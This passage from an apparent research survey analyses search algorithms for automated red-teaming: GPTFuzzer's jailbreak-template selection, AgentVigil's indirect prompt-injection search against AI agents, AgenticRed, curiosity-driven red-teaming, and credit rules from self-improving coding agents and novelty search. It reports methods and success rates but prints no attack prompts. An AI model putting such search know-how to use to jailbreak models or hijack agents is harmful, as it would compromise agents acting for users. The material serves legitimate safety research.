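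Yu and colleagues compared the selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that is now long out of date. Top-1 success is the share of the 100 questions on which the best template worked, and top-5 success is the share on which at least one of the best five worked. Before any search, the human-written templates had scored 20% on top-1 and 47% on top-5. The 2024 experiment used a new set of questions, on which none of the 77 seeds worked, and averaged results over five runs.

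| Selection rule | Top-1, 2023 | Top-5, 2023 | Top-1, 2024 | Top-5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Round-robin (each template in turn) | 29% | 59% | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Plain MCTS | not tested | not tested | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 57.8% | 85.0% |

Using rewards to choose templates helped substantially in both experiments. UCB beat random choice by about 20 points in top-1 success and 26 in top-5.

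MCTS-Explore's gain over UCB is much smaller, at 4.0 and 3.3 points in the 2024 averages. Yu and colleagues report standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.6 points for MCTS-Explore. If the UCB runs varied similarly, the gaps are about 2.1 and 1.5 standard errors, both below the usual threshold for statistical significance with five runs on each side. Removing one of the five mutation operators lowered top-1 success by 2 to 6 points, so the choice of operators mattered about as much as the choice between UCB and MCTS-Explore.

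Plain MCTS is the most informative row for inherited credit. It passes rewards up the whole tree, without early stopping or an adjustment for path length, and it did slightly worse than UCB, which credits only the parent. Sending credit further back therefore did not help by itself, but the comparison is confounded because plain MCTS can choose only leaves, while UCB can return to any template in the pool. Plain MCTS can no longer choose a good parent once that parent has a surviving child, which could have hidden a benefit from the credit.

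MCTS-Explore beat plain MCTS by 7.6 and 6.6 points, a clearer lead than it had over UCB. The two MCTS methods differ in the chance p of stopping early and in the adjustment of rewards by α and β, and nobody tested either change alone. Yu and colleagues found fairly stable results for α from 0.1 to 0.5, β from 0 to 0.5 and p from 0.1 to 0.3. If a fivefold change in the penalty α makes little difference, early stopping may account for most of the gain, since it lets the search mutate parent prompts again. A run with p = 0.1 and no penalty would test this.

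### A lopsided tree

Yu and colleagues also drew the family trees that four of the rules produced. Random and round-robin selection gave fairly balanced trees. UCB's tree was extremely lopsided, with most of the new templates descending from a small part of the pool. MCTS-Explore's tree was in between. It tried more branches than UCB and then focused more on the productive ones. In the 2024 drawings, plain MCTS also produced a lopsided tree.

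These drawings are the best evidence in this work that a search guided by reward can concentrate on one lineage. UCB can cause this because one early success raises a template's average, which leads to more children and more chances to succeed. But the drawings don't include a measure of imbalance. They also show only ancestry, which doesn't establish how varied the templates are, since templates from one ancestor can differ a lot and those from many ancestors can be nearly alike. The balanced trees also came from the least successful searches.

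The success figures can be used to check whether MCTS-Explore's best templates were more varied than UCB's. If the best five were near-copies, the other four would add little to the best one. In the 2024 averages, they added 27.2 percentage points under MCTS-Explore and 27.9 under UCB, which is 64% and 60% of the questions that the best template had missed. By this measure, MCTS-Explore's more balanced tree gave at most slightly more variety. The measure is crude because five versions of one trick could each work on somewhat different questions.

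Neither experiment measured the number of distinct failures. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's new templates often share expressions and structure with the human-written ones, and that the search has difficulty finding new patterns of attack. A better rule for choosing parents cannot help much if the mutations keep producing the same kind of template.

### What the search throws away

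MCTS-Explore can credit only templates in the tree, and it adds a new one only if it works on at least one question. In the five-bit trap, it would discard 11110 before that string could produce 11111. Inherited credit can therefore help a template that works on one question and has excellent descendants, but not one that works on none.

Another GPTFuzzer experiment suggests that this loss could matter. Of the 77 human-written templates, 47 failed on every question against Llama 2. Yu and colleagues ran the search from those 47 alone, with the usual 50,000 queries, and reached 53% top-1 and 93% top-5 success, compared with 60% and 87% from all 77. Templates that scored zero were evidently good enough parents, but the program would have discarded them if they had been mutants.

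This is only limited evidence. People had written and shared those templates because they worked on some model, and nearly all of them still worked on ChatGPT or on Vicuna, another open model of the time. Failed mutants have no such record, and most may be worthless. Keeping them all would also fill the pool with candidates that the search has no way to rank.

Top-1 and top-5 success rates both varied more with the choice of seeds than between UCB and MCTS-Explore in the same paper. Across four sets of starting templates, all tested with the same selection rule, top-1 success ranged from 47% to 60% and top-5 success from 87% to 96%.

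### AgentVigil: passing up visits and rewarding new tasks

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. The attack is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a product review. The search looks for wordings that make the agent follow the hidden instructions instead of the user's. Each test task pairs a user's goal with an attacker's goal.

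A seed's score is its success rate plus a bonus for tasks that no earlier seed had broken:

score = successes / tasks tested + C × (newly broken tasks / tasks tested)

Suppose C = 1 and two seeds each face 40 tasks. One succeeds on 12, all of which earlier seeds had already broken, and scores 0.30. The other succeeds on 10, including four new ones, and scores 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. The search favors the second seed despite its lower success rate. This scoring restores some of what AlphaFuzz had, because repeating an old success earns less than a new one.

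Unlike GPTFuzzer, AgentVigil passes no credit for success to a seed's ancestors, although it uses a family tree and describes its method as MCTS-based. Each seed keeps its own score, and each new seed adds 1 to the visit count of every ancestor. The program ranks all seeds by score plus a bonus that shrinks as visits grow, so a seed with many descendants becomes less likely to be chosen, whether or not those descendants succeeded. In the trap, the arrival of 11111 would make the program slightly less likely to return to 11110. This method spreads the search away from crowded lineages, which is closer in purpose to fitness sharing.

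The published algorithm also adds every new seed to the pool, even failures, so 11110 would stay in it with a low score and a large bonus for having few visits.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo for personal assistants and VWA-adv for agents that use websites. OpenAI has since replaced the targets they used.

| Benchmark and target | Handcrafted baseline | Initial corpus | After the search |
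|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues gathered the templates in the initial corpus from earlier research, online sources and their own ideas. This corpus accounts for 25 of the 33 points gained over the baseline on AgentDojo and 18 of the 34 on VWA-adv. The searches were short, with about 30 new prompts on AgentDojo and 100 on VWA-adv, so no lineage could grow very deep.

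The figures after the search appear to count every task that at least one prompt had broken. That total can't fall as a program tries more prompts, even if it picks them badly. On VWA-adv, the five highest-scoring prompts together broke 60% of the tasks, compared with the 70% reported after the search. The total measures coverage of a set of user tasks and attacker goals, but a single weakness in the agent could account for many of them.

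To test whether the search did better than chance, Wang and colleagues replaced both the scoring and the selection rule with random choice. Coverage on AgentDojo then rose markedly more slowly. Because they replaced both parts at once, either the bonus for new tasks or the visit counts might account for the whole difference. In another run, they kept the search but started it from the handcrafted baseline prompts. That run stopped improving after about four of the ten rounds, so a good search rule did not make up for a weak starting set.

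The prompts were also specialized to the models used in the search. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the five best prompts from the AgentDojo search succeeded on 3% of the tasks used in the search, while the handcrafted baseline succeeded on 12%. For VWA-adv, the figures were 31% and 47%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler prompts. The search scored prompts by their results on OpenAI's models, so it would not have kept simpler prompts just because they worked on Claude.

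## Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging a parent by all its descendants

GPTFuzzer's experiments did not measure how well a prompt's own results predict those of its descendants. Researchers have measured the equivalent for coding agents, which are language models inside programs that let them edit files and run commands. Some agents can also edit that program, which produces a modified copy, and repeated edits produce a family tree. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026; earlier version October 2025) describes a search that chooses which agent to modify next by pooling the results of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

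The Huxley-Gödel Machine is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, and the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will improve its expected performance. Such proofs are rarely practical, so later systems test their agents on programming tasks instead. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always modifies the agent with the best score so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) picks which agent to modify at random, with odds that depend on each agent's score and number of children. Both methods are based on the assumption that agents that solve more tasks will have better descendants.

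### Own scores and descendants' scores

To test this assumption, Wang and colleagues used the trees that the three methods had grown to check how well each method's selection score predicted the highest success rate among an agent's descendants. For SICA and DGM, the predictor was the agent's own success rate. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), it was the pooled success rate of the clade, excluding the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant, because that branch included the result being predicted.

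The tasks were 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and the programming exercises in Polyglot. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM (own score) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
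| HGM (clade) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicts the score of its best descendant. Squaring the weighted correlations shows that it accounts for about 8–20% of the variation, compared with 39–61% for the pooled rate.

Each method grew its own tree, which partly confounds the comparison. SICA and DGM use the same predictor but get correlations that differ by up to 0.16, so the tree matters. An agent's own score might have predicted better or worse on HGM's tree. HGM's lead is also small in the unweighted SWE-bench figures. The corrected pooled rate is undefined for an agent with only one child, because removing the best branch leaves no data. The correlations therefore cannot show whether pooling works for the potential hitchhikers in the Event Takeover Value experiments, whose descendants all come through one child.

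Pooling also makes each estimate less noisy. A success rate based on 15 tests has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, and that noise weakens its correlation with whatever it is used to predict. Part of HGM's advantage may therefore come from having more tests behind each estimate, which has little to do with ancestry.

### Clade metaproductivity and Thompson sampling

Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected performance of the agent that the search would finally select from its clade. They prove that a search with access to the exact value could imitate a Gödel machine. The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that only the final agent's performance matters, each modification uses one unit of budget, proofs use none, and a test's expected result does not depend on when the test is run or what came before it.

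No search knows this value, so HGM estimates it from results so far:

estimated clade metaproductivity = successes in the clade / all trials in the clade

Two invented agents show the difference that pooling makes:

| Agent | Own results | Descendants' results | Pooled results | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 40 | 0.30 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 20 of 30 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 |

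A search guided by own scores would favor A, while HGM favors B.

An agent with few trials may be better than its estimate suggests, so HGM uses Thompson sampling instead of always picking the agent with the highest estimate. It draws a random plausible success rate for each agent and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws come from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as trials accumulate. The distribution's two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one, so A's draw comes from Beta(13, 29) and B's from Beta(25, 17). A's draw would be higher than B's less than 1% of the time. If the draws used only each agent's own results, A's would be higher about 80% of the time. A new agent with no trials is equally likely to draw any number from 0 to 1, so its draw would be higher than B's about 40% of the time.

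The full search repeats these steps:

1. **Decide whether to breed or test.** If the tree has no more than N^0.6 agents, where N is the number of tests so far, the program creates a new agent. Otherwise, it tests an existing one.
2. **Breed.** The program makes a draw for every agent using its clade's results. The winner modifies itself, and the new agent joins the tree.
3. **Test.** The program makes a draw for every agent using only its own results. The winner attempts one task, and the result counts for that agent and all its ancestors.

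As the budget runs out, the program multiplies both parameters of each beta distribution by a growing factor. This reduces the spread of the draws, so the program is more likely to select the candidates with the highest estimates.

The definition concerns the best agent in a clade, but the estimate is an average, which many weak descendants could pull down. Choosing which agents to test by their own results helps to correct this, because strong agents then get more tests and so have more weight in the average.

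Unlike GPTFuzzer, HGM compares all agents directly instead of descending from the root, so it can return to any agent that already has children. It also keeps new agents that fail their tests, so the equivalent of 11110 in the five-bit trap would stay available. But like GPTFuzzer, it doesn't correct for hitchhikers. If B were the only child of a failed agent P, P would inherit all 40 trials from B's clade and look almost as good as B.

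### What the benchmarks can and cannot separate

All three methods started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. The rule in step 1 allows HGM about 55 agents on that budget, with an average of 15 tests each. The searches used GPT-5 models for SWE-bench and Qwen3-Coder models for Polyglot, all from 2025 and no longer current.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
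|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM did best on both benchmarks, but its lead over DGM on SWE-bench is only 34 tasks to 32. Its savings in computing time are much larger. Some of these savings probably come from breeding and testing agents in parallel, which is unrelated to how HGM assigns credit. HGM also tests one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor agent early. Wang and colleagues did not run a version that kept these features but selected parents by their own scores, so the results do not show how much clade credit contributed.

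In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the best agent's score improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it solved 83, compared with 72 for its starting agent, so the improvement carried over to new tasks. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent running on the same model, solved 82.

### Should distant descendants count less?

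HGM gives a great-grandchild's result the same weight as a child's. *Beyond the Node* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) objects that each edit moves a program further from its ancestor, so after several edits a success may owe more to recent changes than to the ancestor. The paper's system, Clade-AHD, uses a language model to write problem-solving rules for tasks such as finding short delivery routes. Like HGM, it uses clade credit and Thompson sampling, but it multiplies a descendant's evidence by 0.8 for each generation separating the descendant from the ancestor.

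Suppose B's descendants are a child with 3 successes in 10 trials, a grandchild with 8 in 10 and a great-grandchild with 9 in 10. With a discount of 0.8 per generation, B's clade has 4 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 8 + 0.512 × 9 = 16.1 successes in 29.5 trials. Its estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and its draws become more variable because it has fewer effective trials.

This rule limits the weight of each distant descendant but not necessarily their total weight. With a discount of 0.8, if every candidate has two children, each generation has twice as many members as the last and 1.6 times the total weight, so the most distant generation still counts the most. Lai and colleagues derive a limit on total influence, but at this discount it applies only if candidates have fewer than 1.25 children on average.

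They removed one component at a time and averaged the results over three runs:

| Component removed | Loss on the travelling salesman problem | Loss on the knapsack problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that abandons weak clades | 7.75% | 0.15% |
| Gradual narrowing of the draws | 6.66% | 0.42% |
| Discount by distance | 4.95% | 0.14% |
| Adaptive scaling of scores | 1.87% | 0.06% |
| Extra artificial trials to steady the estimates | 1.87% | 0.86% |

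The discount appears to matter on the first problem and hardly at all on the second. But the label for the variant without it, "w/o Depth-Attenuated Credit", could mean equal credit for all descendants or no credit from descendants. Only the equal-credit version would test the objection to HGM.

A separate experiment compared discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. With a factor of 0, which removes all credit from descendants, the search converged prematurely. The best factor was 0.8, the closest of the three to HGM's factor of 1. This supports using descendants' results, but it does not support discounting them, because the experiment did not test a factor of 1. In the 2006 experiments on Event Takeover Value, decay also mattered less than expected.

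The published pseudocode differs from the formulas in the text. Taken literally, it adds each result in full to every ancestor's record and then combines the records of the whole clade using the discount, which counts the same result several times. A great-grandchild's result gets a weight of 2.95, while the ancestor's own result gets a weight of 1. A discount factor of 0 would give all descendants equal credit instead of none. The formulas do what Lai and colleagues describe, and their program may follow the formulas, but anyone who reuses the method should check which version the code implements.

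### LineageEvo: dividing the budget among lineages

Clade credit does not stop one successful family from taking most of the budget. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with LineageEvo, which searches for formulas that predict stock returns. Each of ten initial formulas starts a lineage, and a child with two parents joins the lineage of the parent that supplies its main structure.

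The program first chooses a lineage and then a parent within it. A lineage's probability of being chosen is

0.8 × (its share of quality) + 0.2 × (its share of smallness)

A lineage's quality is the score of its best living member, and its smallness is 1/(1 + n), where n is its number of living members. The program divides each lineage's quality by the total quality of all lineages, and does the same for smallness, to get the shares.

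In an invented example, a pool has two lineages. X has 20 members and a best score of 0.05, and Y has 4 members and a best score of 0.04. X's share of quality is 56% and its share of smallness is 19%, so it gets 48% of the breeding opportunities and Y gets 52%. If all members scored as well as the best in their lineage, and the program instead chose individuals in proportion to their scores, X would get 86%. Under LineageEvo's rule, near-copies do not increase a lineage's share, because only its best member counts towards quality.

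Liu and colleagues compared this with selection by individual score:

| Measure | Individual selection | Lineage selection |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive correlation | 0.0381 | 0.0512 |
| Lineage entropy | 0.405 | 2.154 |
| Average structural distance | 0.509 | 0.747 |
| Effective number of structures | 37.9 | 41.9 |

Entropy measures how evenly the pool is divided among lineages. An entropy of 0.405 is equivalent to 1.5 equally sized lineages, and 2.154 to 8.6. Dividing the budget therefore kept most of the starting lineages alive, and it also improved quality. But the effective number of distinct structures rose by only 11%. Even a pool dominated by one or two lineages contained many different structures, so counting surviving lineages is a poor substitute for measuring variety directly.

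The two versions probably differed in more than the selection formula. LineageEvo also limits each lineage to 40% of the pool. An entropy of 0.405 is impossible under that limit, so the version with individual selection must have lacked it, which could account for some of the difference.

For each lineage, LineageEvo keeps notes on which changes have helped or hurt, and gives them to the language model when it writes a new formula. Another ablation removed these notes, which lowered the predictive correlation from 0.0512 to 0.0390, nearly as much as removing lineage selection. Removing the notes shared by all lineages lowered it only to 0.0495. Knowing what has worked in a lineage can therefore help a search in ways other than choosing parents. Within the chosen lineage, a parent's chances depend on its own score, and LineageEvo does not pass credit back to ancestors.

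### From coding agents to red teaming

Clade credit would be easy to track in a red-teaming search. A judge that returns success or failure provides the necessary counts, and updating the ancestors' records takes no extra queries to the target. Pooling results across a clade should also help when the target's responses vary between attempts, because each estimate then uses more attempts.

Clade credit would not correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake, because every false success would still earn credit. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its search chooses parents by clade credit, as HGM does, but periodically replaces its evaluator with one that does better on examples with known answers. It then erases all results that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates the clade totals. On a coding benchmark, its best agent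 passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a version with a fixed evaluator. Both versions used clade credit, so the difference is evidence for improving the evaluator during a search, not for the credit rule. A red-teaming search that changes its judge would need a similar reset, or ancestors would keep credit for successes that the new judge rejects.

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) is closer to HGM in what it evolves. It uses a language model to write whole red-teaming systems, each a program that generates attacks. The language model is given an archive of earlier systems with their success rates and writes several new ones. AgenticRed tests these on a small set of requests, keeps the one with the highest attack success rate, evaluates it more fully and adds it to the archive.

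AgenticRed therefore has no explicit rule for choosing parents. The language model can take ideas from anything in the archive, and a system gets no credit for later systems that borrow from it. Adding clade credit would first require recording which earlier systems each new one drew on.

AgenticRed's search began with two systems. Against Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, the weaker one succeeded on 4% of requests and the stronger one on about 50%. Within six generations, the search produced a system that reached 96%. When Yuan and colleagues reran the search without the stronger system in the starting archive, it stopped improving after the second generation.

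Starting material also mattered greatly for GPTFuzzer and AgentVigil, but its effect here has two possible explanations. The language model may have been unable to invent the missing method. Or it may have written weak systems that could have led to that method, but that the program discarded because it keeps only the top scorer in each generation. Clade credit could help only in the second case, and only if the program kept those weak systems long enough to have descendants.

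### What the credit should reward

HGM looks for one excellent agent, so it matters little if most of its final tree comes from one family. Red teaming, however, aims to find many kinds of failure. If every success earns credit, a prompt family that exploits one weakness will breed more often, producing similar prompts that succeed in the same way. This can narrow the search even when credit correctly identifies the most productive ancestors.

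One alternative is to give credit only for kinds of failure that are new to the search. Suppose A and B are now prompts with the same results as in the earlier example. All 24 successes in B's clade expose one kind of failure, while the 12 in A's clade expose five other kinds. B's estimate becomes 1/40, or 0.025, and A's becomes 5/40, or 0.125. The search now favors A, and a clade that keeps producing the same kind of failure gradually loses its advantage.

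This rule requires someone to decide what counts as a new kind of failure, and a definition based on wording would reward paraphrases of the same attack. New kinds will also be much rarer than successes, so estimates will be noisier. A search can discover each kind only once, so past discoveries may not predict future ones well, and A's clade may already have found everything it can. This breaks an assumption behind HGM's theorem, that earlier tests do not affect the expected result of later ones. Older discoveries might therefore need to count less, whatever their distance in the family tree.

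Existing systems cover different parts of the idea:

| | Any success earns credit | Something new earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit stays with the candidate** | AgenticRed's main search | AgentVigil's bonus for new tasks; AgenticRed's diversity search |
| **Credit also goes to ancestors** | HGM; GPTFuzzer's MCTS-Explore | AlphaFuzz |

AlphaFuzz tests ordinary software, where an input is clearly new if it reaches a branch of code that no earlier input reached. Some MAP-Elites searches come close to judging a parent by all its descendants, because they credit a parent when its child earns a place in the grid.

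Some evidence suggests that rewarding success narrows a search. GPTFuzzer's family trees became lopsided under some reward-based rules. In Clade-AHD, visits became less evenly spread among the main branches during the search, and entropy fell from 0.696 to 0.572, but the program is designed to narrow its draws. LineageEvo's comparison shows that even without inherited credit, selecting individuals by score can leave one or two lineages dominant. Inherited credit may add to this effect, but none of these experiments measures by how much.

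The evidence that rewarding novelty widens a search is also incomplete. In AgenticRed's diversity search, a system's fitness was the average distance between its successful attacks and the most similar earlier ones. The attacks spread out over the generations, but the published curves don't include a search rewarded only for success, so some of the spread might have happened without the novelty reward.

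Changing the reward may not be enough if the language model keeps proposing the same ideas. In one of AgenticRed's main searches, the chosen system used the same two techniques in all ten generations and a third in eight. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the language model's training on existing red-teaming research. A direct test of the argument would run the same search twice, with the same starting prompts, mutations, budget and clade credit. One run would reward every success and the other only new kinds of failure. Researchers would then count the distinct failures in each run.

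## Novelty search: the deceptive maze and its use on language models

Novelty search rewards a candidate for being unlike earlier ones, whether or not it succeeds. It can therefore give credit before any failure has been found, unlike a search that rewards only new kinds of failure. The best-known demonstration of novelty search is a robot in a maze.

### Moving away from the goal

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot to a goal within a fixed time. They used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. The ordinary fitness score was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. In the harder of their two mazes, this score creates a deceptive landscape, like the five-bit trap, because dead ends run towards the goal. A robot stuck behind a wall can score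 well, while a robot on the real route must first move away from the goal and score worse.

For novelty search, Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behavior as its final position and ignored the route. The novelty of robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbors among the current population and an archive of earlier robots, and dist is the squared straight-line distance between final positions. A robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold joins the archive.

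Suppose k is 3, the goal is at (10, 2), and three earlier robots stopped at (11, 10), (10, 12) and (13, 14). Two new robots, X and Y, then finish their runs:

| Robot | Final position | Distance from goal | Squared distances to the three nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 10) | 8 | 1, 4, 25 | 10 |
| Y | (40, 30) | 41 | 985, 1,224, 1,241 | 1,150 |

A search guided by fitness would breed from X, and novelty search would breed from Y. Y's advantage is temporary. If three of Y's children stop two units away from it, Y's novelty falls to 4, even though Y has not changed.

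Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with a population of 250 and up to 250,000 evaluations per run. The methods differed only in how they scored candidates.

| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations to solve it | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

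On the hard maze, search guided by fitness did no better than search guided by random numbers. The paper reports three successes for the fitness-guided search in one passage and four in a later one. NEAT already applies a form of fitness sharing to networks with similar structures, but the structural diversity this maintains was not enough to get the fitness-guided search out of the dead ends.

The second task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Here the behavior was the robot's position at each second. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for fitness-based search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 meters, compared with 6.8 meters for fitness-based search. Novelty search also had more varied results, with a standard deviation of 2.57 meters compared with 1.04. More than 40%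 of the fitness-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, probably because falling forwards scores better than the first clumsy attempts at walking.

### When being different is useful

Novelty search works in the maze because the walls make new places hard to reach. Once robots have stopped in all the easy places, they have to steer around obstacles to reach a new one, and they need the same skill to reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley tested this explanation by removing two of the outer walls, so that a robot could earn novelty indefinitely by stopping at slightly different places outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search in 2.

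The number of possible behaviors seems to matter less. When the researchers recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, making each behavior a list of 400 numbers, performance did not fall significantly. They attribute this to NEAT trying simple networks first. The search also still worked when they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and recorded only the robot's final square, though it needed about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as before.

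Describing a robot only by its fitness did far more harm, and the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. This description treats all robots at the same distance from the goal as identical, so the search can overlook a robot that has made progress along the real route when another in a dead end is equally far from the goal. A description of behavior can therefore be quite crude, as long as it distinguishes the useful intermediate steps.

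Minimal-criteria novelty search addresses the problem of the open maze by counting a candidate's novelty only if the candidate passes a basic test. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, which introduced the method in 2010, starts from the observation that organisms live in many different ways but must all survive and reproduce. In the open maze, a suitable test might be that the robot finishes inside the original boundary.

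In red teaming, a test that requires each prompt to have some success would discard the same failed intermediate prompts that GPTFuzzer discards. A test that requires prompts to be readable and relevant to the risk being studied would exclude nonsense without excluding failures. With any such test, the search has no guidance until a prompt passes.

### Uniform sampling and what it depends on

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behavior space, rather than drifting at random once it has visited everywhere it can reach. Roughly, a crowded region has low novelty, so selection favors sparser regions until the density evens out. Uniform sampling would be valuable because a program can't sample behaviors directly and can only create networks or prompts and observe what they do.

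This result describes a model and holds only in the long run, so it gives no guarantee for a search with a fixed budget. The three researchers checked the model against one classic novelty-search experiment. "Uniform" also means uniform in the chosen description of behavior. If that description has 1,000 equally sized regions and one contains a serious failure, 1,000 uniform samples still have a 37% chance of missing it. The samples also don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter that failure.

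Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, show that how evenly novelty search covers a behavior space also depends on the distance measure, the mutations and the archive. Their behavior space is a spiral with 15 turns. Two points near the outside, one full turn apart, are about 0.06 apart in a straight line but 5.3 apart along the spiral. A search that uses straight-line distance treats them as neighbors, although a lineage must follow the spiral to get from one to the other.

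They tried both ways of measuring distance with unbiased mutation and with mutation that favored moving outwards, running each combination 20 times for 1,000 generations without an archive. Only distance along the spiral with unbiased mutation covered the whole space. An unlimited archive could compensate for the wrong distance and the biased mutation, because it eventually made the outer turns crowded enough to send the search back towards the center. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 candidates were too small to do this, and reliable coverage in a single run took an archive of more than 1,000. An archive of 250 was enough to solve Lehman and Stanley's maze in all 40 runs, but reaching one goal is easier than covering a space evenly.

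A growing archive can also give a false impression of progress. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, ran a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space, measuring distance between candidates instead of between their behaviors. The archive kept growing, but within 500 generations new entries were only filling gaps between old ones, for all seven combinations of population size and number of children. Reaching this point took longer when the program drew parents directly from the archive.

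### Novelty and inherited credit

Novelty search passes no credit to ancestors, yet it tends to favor parents whose children behave in many different ways. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) measured this in the maze by making 5,000 extra children from each network and counting how many of 2,500 floor cells they reached. The share of cells reached rose early and stayed high through 1,000 generations. The paper's explanation is that a candidate loses its novelty as soon as others end up nearby, so the lineages that last are those that keep reaching new places.

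Salehi and colleagues propose making the credit explicit. Their search divides the behavior space into cells and gives each parent a score based on how many empty cells its children fill:

new score = τ × old score + (1 − τ) × parent's share of this generation's newly filled cells

Suppose τ is 0.5, a parent's old score is 0.2, and its children fill 3 of the 10 cells newly filled in this generation. Its new score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. When the program used these scores to choose which archived candidates to breed from again, coverage of the spiral improved greatly in every run. This is inherited credit over one generation. It resembles the rule proposed for a red-teaming version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but it rewards new behavior whether or not the child succeeds. The evidence comes only from the spiral, where a single path connects any two points.

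### What counts as behavior in a language model

In the maze, the search edits a neural network and measures where the robot stops, whereas in red teaming it edits a prompt and could measure at least three things.

Comparing the text of the prompts takes the fewest resources, since the program can do it before sending them. However, this measures changes to the prompt rather than the target's behavior. Two prompts about unrelated subjects may rely on the same trick, and two nearly identical prompts may cause different failures.

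The target's response is closer to behavior in the sense used in the maze experiment. But a model can word a refusal in many ways, and a search that rewards varied responses may collect refusals that differ only in wording. Harmful answers on two subjects can also come from the same weakness.

Another option is the target's internal state, the numerical activity inside the model as it processes the prompt. This might distinguish failures whose outputs look alike. But it requires access to the model's internals, and someone would still have to show that distant internal states correspond to different failures.

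Text may therefore resemble the maze without its outer walls. A program can always change the subject or the phrasing, and so score as novel without revealing anything new about the target. Lehman and Stanley advise ignoring features of behavior unrelated to the objective, but in red teaming it is often unclear beforehand which features those are. Sorting responses by type of failure would be closer to recording the robot's final position, if the judge can sort them reliably.

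### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Novelty rewards for language models come mainly from reinforcement learning, where researchers call them curiosity. Curiosity research overlaps with novelty search; *BR-NS* (2021), for example, adapted a curiosity method to estimate novelty without an archive.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained an attacking model with a reward for novelty as well as success. There is no population and there are no lineages. Training adjusts a single attacker, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, towards prompts that earn a high reward. The reward has five parts:

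- the toxicity of the target's response, as scored by a classifier
- a small penalty for drifting away from the text that the original GPT-2 would write
- a small bonus for randomness in the attacker's output
- a penalty for sharing word sequences with earlier prompts
- a penalty for resembling earlier prompts in meaning, measured from numerical representations of the text

Both similarity penalties have a weight of 1, the same as toxicity. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 for toxicity and 0.8 on each kind of similarity. Leaving aside the two small terms, its reward is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.7. A second prompt scores 0.6 for toxicity and has similarities of 0.2 and 0.3, so its reward is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. The attacker learns to write more prompts like the second.

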